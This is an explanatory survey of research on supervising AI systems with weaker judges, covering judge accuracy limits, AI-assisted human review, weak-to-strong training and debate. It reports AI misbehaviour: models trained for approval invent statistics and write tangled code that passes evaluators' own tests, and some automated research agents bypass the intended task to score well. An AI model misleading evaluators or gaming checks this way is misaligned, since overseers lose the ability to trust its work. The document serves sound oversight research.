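
According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most systems for evaluating models with AI judges either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on rules of thumb, such as asking the judge several times. A developer can instead use a few expert labels to estimate the judge's systematic error and subtract it. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt worked out how much this correction could achieve.

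Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a new model's answers are right. An AI judge accepts 80 per cent of 10,000 answers. Experts mark a random sample of 100 and accept 90, but the judge accepts 80 of the same 100. The judge's acceptance rate seems to be ten percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 90 per cent. This method is right on average, but the correction is uncertain because it comes from only 100 expert labels.

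The theorem assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, and that experts label a random sample. It also assumes that the correction method is unbiased, meaning that on average it neither overestimates nor underestimates the share of the model's answers that are right. If the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are, no such method can reduce the number of expert labels needed for a given precision by more than half. This holds however many verdicts the judge gives.

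When a is no greater than b, the new model is at least as good at the task as the judge is at marking it. This would often be the case when the new model is the most capable one, at least on tasks where marking an answer is about as hard as producing one.

To illustrate the proof, suppose 90 of a model's 100 answers are right, so its accuracy, b, is 0.9. The judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also ten right ones. Its verdicts are correct on 90 answers, so its accuracy, a, is also 0.9.

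1. Let c be the chance that an answer is right once the judge's verdict is known. All 80 accepted answers are right, so for them c is 1. Half of the 20 rejected answers are right, so for them c is 0.5.

2. Before the verdict, the variance of an answer's true score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, is b(1 − b), or 0.09. After the verdict it is c(1 − c), which averages 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. Even with unlimited verdicts, experts still have to resolve this remaining uncertainty. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can reduce the number of expert labels by a factor greater than the ratio of the two variances, here 0.09/0.05, or 1.8.

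3. Now imagine guessing that each answer is right with probability c. The guess matches the truth with probability c² + (1 − c)², which equals 1 − 2c(1 − c). Some further algebra shows that if a is between one half and b, these guesses match the truth no more often than b on average. The average of c(1 − c) must then be at least (1 − b)/2.

4. The largest possible saving is therefore b(1 − b) divided by (1 − b)/2. This equals 2b, which is never more than 2.

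The judge in the example reaches the limit of 1.8. If a precise estimate would take 1,000 expert labels without a judge, it would still take about 556 with this one. A judge that accepted every answer would also be right 90 per cent of the time, but it would be useless because its verdicts would contain no information about which answers were wrong.

High agreement also does little to guarantee that a judge ranks models correctly. A judge that matches the truth 85 per cent of the time could, in the worst case, overrate one model by 15 percentage points and underrate another by 15. It could therefore misorder two models whose true scores are almost 30 points apart.

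A judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose it grades 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers as the key, and 80 of those answers are right. Two better models also get those 80 right, plus some of the other 20, for totals of 85 and 95 right answers. The first model contradicts the judge on five questions, so the judge gives it 95 marks. The second contradicts the judge on 15 and gets only 85.

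Dorner and colleagues found that real judges could also badly distort rankings. They used answers from Llama 3 70B, which were 79 per cent accurate, as the answer key to rank ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The resulting ranking was very different from the true one. A simulated judge that was only 60 per cent accurate but made its mistakes at random produced an almost perfect ranking.

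In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible saving with yes-or-no verdicts was below a factor of two, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below two, even for some judges that were better than the model they evaluated.

### Where the limit does not apply

A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model it marks can save more labels. If it makes half as many, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four, and if it makes a tenth as many, to a factor of 20. These higher limits can apply when a strong judge marks a weaker model, and on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

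The theorem assumes that experts label answers chosen at random from the whole set. A judge that is worse than the model overall might be better in some subjects, and a developer could sample each subject separately to exploit this. But this helped little when GPT-4 judged two stronger models on MMLU's 57 subjects. The possible reduction in expert labels stayed below a factor of two in every subject.

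A developer might also accept a somewhat biased estimate, a case the theorem does not cover. In the worked example, the biased AI labels were the better choice for a developer with only ten human labels. But the developer needs evidence that the bias is small, and on questions the judge cannot answer, that evidence would usually have to come from experts.

The theorem is about measuring how good a model is, and training may tolerate worse labels than measurement does. In Google's study, labels that agreed with people only 63 per cent of the time still led to better summaries. The theorem matters for training mainly because developers have to measure the trained model, possibly with a judge no better than that model.

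Dorner and colleagues note that crowdworkers, like AI judges, would save at most half of the expert labels if they were less accurate than the model they grade.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using several different judges can reduce systematic error if each judge errs in its own way. Suppose k judges have errors of equal variance v, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. The variance of their average error is then:

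v × (r + (1 − r)/k)

Averaging ten judges cuts the variance of their error to a tenth if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 55% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of judges can reduce the variance below half. This may help explain why Zhou's panel of three models still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Counting agreements would be misleading, because accurate models often agree even when their mistakes are unrelated. Two such models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent. The researchers therefore used a measure with the same form as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy.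 It counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same, and it also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

Thirty-nine models then answered 8,707 difficult questions from many subjects, once by choosing from a list and once in their own words. Nine AI judges marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

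Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, getting 51 per cent right compared with 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

Models similar to the judge might get higher marks because they are better, so the researchers also controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A developer therefore cannot remove the bias just by using a different model as the judge, even one from another company.

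A likely reason is that a judge without an answer key can only compare an answer with the one it would have given. It therefore tends to accept wrong answers that match its own and reject right answers that contradict it. The judge's preference for similar models would then be strongest on the questions where the judge most needs correcting.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this continues, adding another leading model as a judge will become less useful as a check. More capable models make fewer mistakes, so the number of shared mistakes could still fall, but the remaining ones would be harder for another model to catch.

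Agreement among AI judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Magis-Bench* (2026) used four leading models to mark 23 models' answers to 74 questions from Brazilian judicial examinations. The four produced almost the same ranking, with an agreement score of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings. They had the official marking criteria, which probably helped in the same way as the reference answers in *No Free Labels*. Human examiners might still have ranked the models differently.

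### When checking is easier than solving

Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a large number is hard, but checking them takes one multiplication. If most work were like this, a judge could mark answers to questions it could not answer itself. It could then supervise models much better than it at the task, and the limit of two would not apply.

Whether checking an answer is easier than producing one depends on what the answer contains. A judge can test each step of a worked solution to a maths problem. The $7,875 figure for the telephone lease is hard to check without knowing the accounting rule, and an answer that only states a fact may give the judge nothing to check.

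Tan and colleagues had four models solve the questions behind the JudgeBench pairs, then compared each model's score on the questions with its score at judging the pairs.

| Model | Maths: solving | Maths: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging | All questions: solving | All questions: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 75% | 74% | 60% | 55% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 66% | 88% | 64% | 65% | 64% |
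| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 70% | 67% | 50% | 58% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | 64% | 64% | 26% | 40% | 47% |

All four models were better at judging maths than at solving it, but worse at judging code than at writing it. Across all the questions, their scores for judging and answering were close. On the knowledge questions, all four were better at judging, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly and the other two by more. On the reasoning puzzles, Llama was clearly worse at judging, while the other three were about equally good at both or slightly better at judging.

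The advantage in maths may be smaller than it looks. A judge that guesses between two answers can be right half the time if it keeps to its choice, whereas a solver has little chance of guessing the answer to a competition problem. The categories are also small, with 56 maths pairs and 42 coding pairs.

The disadvantage in coding may have been temporary. With more reasoning, o3-mini judged every coding pair correctly, though Tan and colleagues do not report its score for solving the same problems. A programmer can also run the code, which is a different task from judging it by reading.

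Training a model specifically to score answers might also make checking easier. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B picked the right answer in 62 per cent of the JudgeBench pairs, although GPT-4o, a much stronger model, had written all the answers. Llama 3.1 8B without this training scored 41 per cent as a judge. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a reward model rates each answer separately, so its choice stays the same when the order changes. But 62 per cent is also above the 50 per cent expected from consistent guessing, so the small model had some ability to tell which of the stronger model's answers were right.

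The finance questions give less support to the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. When the judges had to choose between two answers without a correct reference, all five agreed with the experts far less often on questions they had themselves got wrong. Their agreement should have stayed high if they could check answers they could not produce. The MMLU results in Dorner's paper cannot settle whether checking is easier, because the judge's verdict there was its own answer to the question, which made judging exactly as hard as solving.

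## People judging with the help of AI critiques

A model that cannot be trusted to judge a task may still help a person judge it, by quoting the relevant passage or pointing to a suspicious line of code. Researchers have tested this help on people who judge poorly without it, using tasks where someone else knows the right answer. These experiments address the oversight claim much more directly than the training experiments do.

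### Laypeople first, experts last

The usual design for such tests is sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of the people supervising it and that of the experts who assess the result. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra illustrated it with medical advice. A large language model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician, along with debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. A group of people with no medical training try to get it to give only sound advice. They may question the model or retrain it, but they may not ask a clinician or consult the medical literature. Clinicians then assess the result.

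The laypeople are in the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any expert. They have a knowledgeable but unreliable assistant and no sure way to tell which of its answers are right. Without the clinicians, a group that had accepted a plausible error would report success. The clinicians also have to give no help until the end, because nobody could give such help once models had surpassed the experts.

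Bowman and colleagues describe the research as two loops. In the inner loop, the laypeople keep working until they are convinced that the model is reliable. In the outer loop, experts check whether the model is in fact reliable, and the researchers improve the method and try again. The goal is a method that lets laypeople succeed in the inner loop on the first attempt, without expert feedback.

### Questioning an unreliable assistant

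Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants could only chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant, and answer keys replaced the experts. The specialist exam questions came from MMLU, and the questions about long stories, which had a five-minute limit, came from QuALITY.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
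| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A person chatting with the model scored about ten percentage points higher than the model's best score on its own. The participants' notes suggest how. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer from the model would not influence them. Others reset the conversation and asked about each option separately, to see whether the model contradicted itself. With the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

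The experiment was small, with each human score based on four people and 100 questions. Each task originally had five participants, but the researchers excluded one from each because they did so well without help, scoring 84 per cent on the exam questions and 89 per cent on the stories. Including them would have broken the assumption that participants lacked something the model could supply. Excluding them also made it harder to see cases where the model was no use.

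Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning worked. This would be impossible on a task without known answers, but accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the work. Overconfidence was a more serious problem. When the group's weighted vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right 81 per cent of the time. Some participants accepted false claims because the model sounded sure and they could not check them.

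### Critiques of summaries

A few months earlier, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had tried a simpler kind of help in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained OpenAI models to write critiques of summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. One story ended by thanking "king Steve", and a model asked to summarise its setting described a medieval kingdom. The critique identified the setting as the video game Minecraft.

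People then listed as many flaws in a summary as they could, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. Those with critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. People working alone found flaws in 54 per cent of the summaries written by a model, and people with critiques found flaws in 78 per cent.

People might list more flaws with a model's help because they accept whatever it suggests. To check this, the researchers had some people write misleading summaries and record the hidden flaw in each. Other people found the hidden flaw 27 per cent of the time alone and 45 per cent of the time with critiques. The writers of the summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid, and accepted 71 per cent of those made with help and 73 per cent of those made without. The critiques therefore improved detection without making people's criticisms noticeably less valid, but even with them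 people missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their task is not very hard for people. It took up to about ten minutes, and participants were told to read only as much of the text as they needed. The critiques probably helped more by reducing how much they had to read than by supplying knowledge they lacked. This is good evidence that AI help makes limited human attention go further, which is what "scalable oversight" meant in 2016, but weaker evidence about tasks beyond human ability.

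### Flaws a model detects but does not mention

A model might be able to identify a poor answer but not explain what is wrong with it, and its critiques would then be of little use to a person. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two answers and then choosing the better one in two ways.

1. The model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the answer with the lower estimate.

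2. The model writes a critique of each answer. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious flaw.

If the first method selects better answers, the model's estimates contain information missing from its critiques. This happened with the summaries, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. It also happened with logic puzzles, but the second method did better on six-digit addition and reading comprehension questions.

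The gap does not prove that a model detected a particular flaw and left it out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might instead recognise the style of a writer whose summaries tend to be poor. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. But a person relying on critiques would still have missed some of what the model could detect.

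### CriticGPT and bugs in code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to programming. OpenAI researchers trained CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4, to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. One task was to write a function that would open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether a file's path started with that name. CriticGPT flagged this as insecure because someone could get round the check by giving another folder a similar name.

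Critiques are also hard to rate, because a rater who has not found the worst bug cannot tell that a critique has missed it. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. They asked the contractors to make sure that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then compared critiques of the altered code, already knowing one bug that a good critique should mention. These comparisons served as the labels for ordinary RLHF.

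Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time on code with inserted bugs, and preferred model-written critiques 63 per cent of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python programming experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think contractors preferred the human critiques less often mainly because they were shorter, and to a lesser extent because the reviewers did not know some of the software libraries involved.

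Both sets of bugs have a drawback as tests of oversight. A human rater had already noticed the natural errors, so people could evidently find them. The inserted bugs were harder to find, but ChatGPT had not made those mistakes itself.

Another test came closer to measuring whether critiques help people find natural errors they would otherwise miss. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without critiques lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers that much only 6 per cent of the time. Selection could explain part of the difference, because the 24 per cent applies only to answers that CriticGPT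 had flagged. The test also had no answer key to check whether the reviewers were right to agree.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft, their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone. These reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so they mainly removed false alarms, which is useful supervision but doesn't catch bugs that CriticGPT missed.

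A thorough review is meant to lead to a correct verdict. Jan Leike, a co-author, described a test of whether the critic helped people reach one in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk he gave after leaving OpenAI. People had to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. They were more accurate on average with the critic, but the difference could have been due to chance, and Leike summed up the result as "a resounding 'maybe'".

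Leike also explained why inserting flaws may still work as a test when sandwiching no longer does. At some point there will be no better expert to hire, but researchers can still add a flaw to an answer and know that the flawed version is probably worse, even if they cannot tell how good the original was. It is difficult, however, to make the inserted flaws resemble a model's real mistakes.

### Training for unaided approval

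The case for giving people AI critiques depends on how badly they judge without them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge less accurately when a model has been trained to win approval.

The researchers used two small models, one that answered QuALITY questions and argued for its answers and one that wrote programs. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. A program earned its reward by passing the problem's two simplest tests. This imitated student evaluators in a pilot study, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

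Without AI help, people then judged 250 answers from each model, before and after reinforcement learning. They had three minutes for a story question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
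| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, people ended up judging less accurately than chance.

Before training, the story model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent, and the model invented better evidence. It supported one wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs,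 so they had not become lazy.

### A dispute about the reward

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious problems with the story experiments. The software had cut the stories so short that the model being trained could not have worked out the answer in roughly 86 to 88 per cent of cases, and the reward models were not given the stories at all. Training could therefore only teach the model to make its answers sound right.

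The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave the full story to both the reward model and the model being trained. They also used a newer model and had it reason in writing. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent; in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. They did not repeat the human study or the other two experiments. About a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result (*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique).

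In a reply printed there, the original team say that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The original paper did not mention this, so readers could reasonably have assumed the set-up was ordinary RLHF.

The human results are still informative, because people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. They are a poor guide to how often this happens when developers train with adequate information. They are more relevant to the oversight claim, which concerns cases where whoever supplies the reward cannot check the answer. Even in those cases, the cut stories probably exaggerated the effect, because the model had no chance to earn its reward honestly. Leike mentions a related result from school maths problems in the talk. Training a model only to get the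 right answer made its solutions harder for people to judge, while training it to convince a small checking model made them easier to judge.

If human approval becomes less reliable as models are trained to obtain it, developers need better supervision. That strengthens the case for AI help, but Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators none, so their results do not show that it works. Replacing the evaluators with an AI judge would not necessarily have helped either. In the story experiments, the models were trained on scores from reward models that had learned from human ratings, and they exploited those reward models. Wen and colleagues add that most tests of critiques and similar aids use less misleading errors. They name the Saunders experiment, with its hidden flaws, as an exception.

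### When the model is better than the person

In Bowman's 2022 study, participants and their AI assistant were about equally good at exam questions, and each could correct the other. More recent studies have used models that are better than the people they help. Help from these models often still makes people more accurate, but mainly on questions the model gets right, and people with help seldom do much better than the model alone.

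*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies with GPT-4. In one, people researched GPT-4's long answers online, and half of them also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. The paper concludes that it is hard to give useful help to people who know that an AI system is usually, but not always, right.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had more success. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, people and an AI fact-checker judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers were accurate. The fact-checker was right on 87.7 per cent and individual people on 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

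The researchers then tried ten ways of helping people with those sentences. Showing them the fact-checker's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quotations worked better, and raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent. But as people gained practice, the quotations stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. Careful human raters had supplied the correct answers, so the task was laborious but people could do it.

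*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) studied a wider gap between human and AI accuracy. On 952 test questions about science, long texts, deception and other subjects, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 68.9 per cent and a majority vote of laypeople scored 49.9 per cent. Passing the model's least certain questions to people raised the combined score by only 0.4 points. The model was wrong and the people right on just 8.9 per cent of questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

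On 122 questions where the model was unsure, people scored 28.4 per cent alone and 38.3 per cent after seeing its two most likely answers with explanations. The model alone scored 37.7 per cent, less than one question below people with its help. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points, which could have been chance, on those it had got wrong.

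The researchers also had the model divide questions into smaller ones and pass the uncertain parts to people. This helped with long texts but not with spotting deception. For example, given a conversation about gardening, the model might produce questions about the gardening advice, so nobody would consider whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

The largest of these studies is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), with 416 raters and 3,957 questions, including questions about whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. In this study, the people were nearly as accurate as the model. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Sonnet as correct human verdicts per 1,000 questions.

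| | Where Sonnet was right (653) | Where Sonnet was wrong (347) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict, people alone | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Majority verdict, people shown up to three answers from Sonnet | 546 | 71 | 617 |

The totals are nearly the same, but the number of Sonnet's mistakes that people avoided fell by more than 40 per cent. Similarly, when Google's Gemini divided the questions into parts, total accuracy rose from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. People recognised 89.7 per cent of a set of detailed unsafe plans when working alone, 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's help and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's.

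Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show that the help caused the changes. If it did, average accuracy is a misleading measure of oversight, because a person who copies a good model will score well without correcting any of its mistakes.

The way help is presented seems to matter a great deal. Jain's raters did best when they saw evidence without a verdict, and some of Bowman's participants asked for facts before opinions. Shi's raters saw finished answers, even when the method was supposed to leave parts of the question to them. In one set of questions, Gemini had filled in 96 per cent of the parts. Neither Shi nor Xu tested critiques that point to a specific flaw, which might be easier to check than a rival answer. Their raters were also laypeople recruited online, and experts might resist bad suggestions better.

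### Who checks the assistant

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, raises a more basic objection in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*. If people approve a new system with an AI assistant's help, their approval is only as reliable as the assistant. The argument for safety then becomes "this system is safe because the system we used as an assistant was safe". Krueger compares this to a proof by induction without a base case, because nobody has yet shown how to build the first safe assistant. Krueger would rather developers build AI systems for simpler tasks that people feel able to judge without such help.

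One commenter replied that the danger comes from how capable models are, regardless of the jobs people give them. If very capable models will exist anyway, people will need trustworthy ones that can do complex work. This is a reason to want a safe assistant, but it does not resolve the circularity.

Saunders and colleagues answer more directly, proposing to start with assistants whose work people can check themselves. Confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it, so a person can use a critic's report without trusting the critic. Leike adds that each further step should also be manageable, because judging an assistant's work should be easier than judging the original task, and a second assistant can make that judgment easier still.

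The answer depends on checking being easier at every step. Saunders and colleagues' counterexample is a plan to solve climate change. Judging it may require answering complex economic questions, and those answers may depend on climate predictions.

People can also check what a critic reports more easily than what it leaves out. If a critic reports three bugs and omits a fourth, a programmer can confirm the three but may never learn of the fourth. Researchers can plant flaws to roughly estimate how often critics miss them, but only for the kinds of flaw they think to plant. Leike suggests training models to introduce flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible, which would make the test harder. The result would still depend on whether those models used their full ability.

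Krueger sees one use for AI help even on tasks that people can judge. Developers could collect verdicts from people with and without assistance, and release a system only if both groups considered it safe. In Shi's study, unassisted people caught more of the model's mistakes, which is a reason to keep the unassisted group. But requiring both groups to agree would also block more safe systems, and it would be little use on tasks where unassisted people can only guess.

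## Weaker models judging stronger ones

Tests with human judges are slow to run, so many researchers use a weak AI model in place of the human to supervise a stronger one. As in sandwiching, the supervisor knows less than the model it supervises, and the tasks have known answers. But researchers can easily repeat the experiment with many pairs of models and see how the results change as the gap in ability grows.

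### Training on a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI established the usual experimental design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. To estimate how well the student could have done with correct labels, they trained another copy of the large model on them.

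The student might have learned to copy the small model, including its mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better because a large model has already learned a lot from text. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some grasp of whether code does what the user asked. The weak labels would then only need to bring out this knowledge.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

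gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the small supervisor answers 60 per cent of test questions correctly, and the ceiling, the large model trained on correct labels, answers 90 per cent. If the student trained on weak labels answers 75 per cent, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points between them, for a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

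| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as commonsense reasoning | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs close in size | Training through models of intermediate size |
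| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training without labels |

The stronger student models nearly always outperformed the weaker models that supervised them. But results were worst for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to AI feedback. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on models far more capable than people unless researchers improved it.

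The students copied some of the weaker models' mistakes. In reward modelling, when the student was much stronger than the model supervising it, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about five more percentage points of the performance gap, but the researchers needed the correct labels to identify that moment.

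On the language tasks, they discouraged copying by changing the loss so that the student could keep a confident prediction when the weak label contradicted it. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. The method relies on the student's judgment being better than the supervisor's. Where nobody has the correct labels to check this, developers would need some other reason to believe it.

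### How a person differs from a weak model

Burns and colleagues warn that future models might copy human errors more readily than the student models in their experiments copied a small model's errors. Future models will be trained on so much human writing that they may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say. In the experiments, larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, but this may not hold when the supervisor is a person.

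The student models had also learned from text by people who could do these tasks well. A model that surpasses people would have no such examples of work at its level, so its knowledge might be harder to bring out. Both differences suggest that the experiments are easier than the problem they are meant to simulate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that their judge and the model it supervised had similar designs and training data. A person and a far more capable AI system would have much less in common, and supervision might fail in different ways. But the researchers also point out that AI companies may use each generation of models to judge the next. The supervisor would then be a weaker AI, so the comparison with a person would matter less.

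### Closing the gap on one dataset

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported a much higher recovery on chat preferences in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then recovered 97 per cent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

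The agents' best method also recovered 94 per cent of the gap on checking maths answers and 47 per cent on checking code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Their second-best method worked on maths but made code results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, it added half a point, which was within the margin of error. They suspect their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude.

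The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score calculated from those labels. The labels therefore influenced the choice of method, although they were not used in training. Some agents also avoided the problem instead of solving it. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths question was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and had the student choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries, which would be harder on a task without an answer key.

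A student can also do well on one set of preferences and badly on another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on weak labels from one collection, such as UltraFeedback, and tested them on other collections of the same broad kind. Their method discourages the student's internal representations from moving far from their state before this training. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. Even so, one student that slightly beat its supervisor on the collection it was trained on scored 2.6 points below the supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

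Le's results also show a weakness in the measure. One student recovered 1,537.5 per cent of the gap, which is possible only when the gap is tiny and the formula divides by a number close to zero. That student's training transferred badly to Anthropic's harmlessness data.

Weak supervision can also help with tasks that take many steps. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, a 2025 study of tasks such as online shopping in a simulated store, found that stronger models trained on a weaker model's attempts consistently outperformed it.

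### Giving the judge an opponent to listen to

In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor gets no help from the stronger model. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to provide that help. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. Its proposers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that a debater does best by arguing for the truth.

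Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model defends its answer unopposed. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped weak judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Some of that benefit probably came from the debaters quoting evidence the judge had not seen. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, found much smaller gains or none on mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which the judge could see everything.

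*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) then tested whether debate gives better training labels than RLAIF-style judging. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer, and another copy of it, the critic, was free to agree or disagree. Both argued their positions for two rounds, and a weaker judge, who could see the question and the answer throughout, labelled the answer right or wrong.

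In consultancy, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic. The researchers also tested a setup closest to ordinary AI feedback, in which the judge saw only the question and the answer. They used 976 competitive programming problems, with hidden tests to check the programs, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver must work out an abstract rule from examples and produce the correct grid.

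### Scoring the judges

A judge that accepts almost everything can look accurate when most answers are right. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. Each group has its own F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

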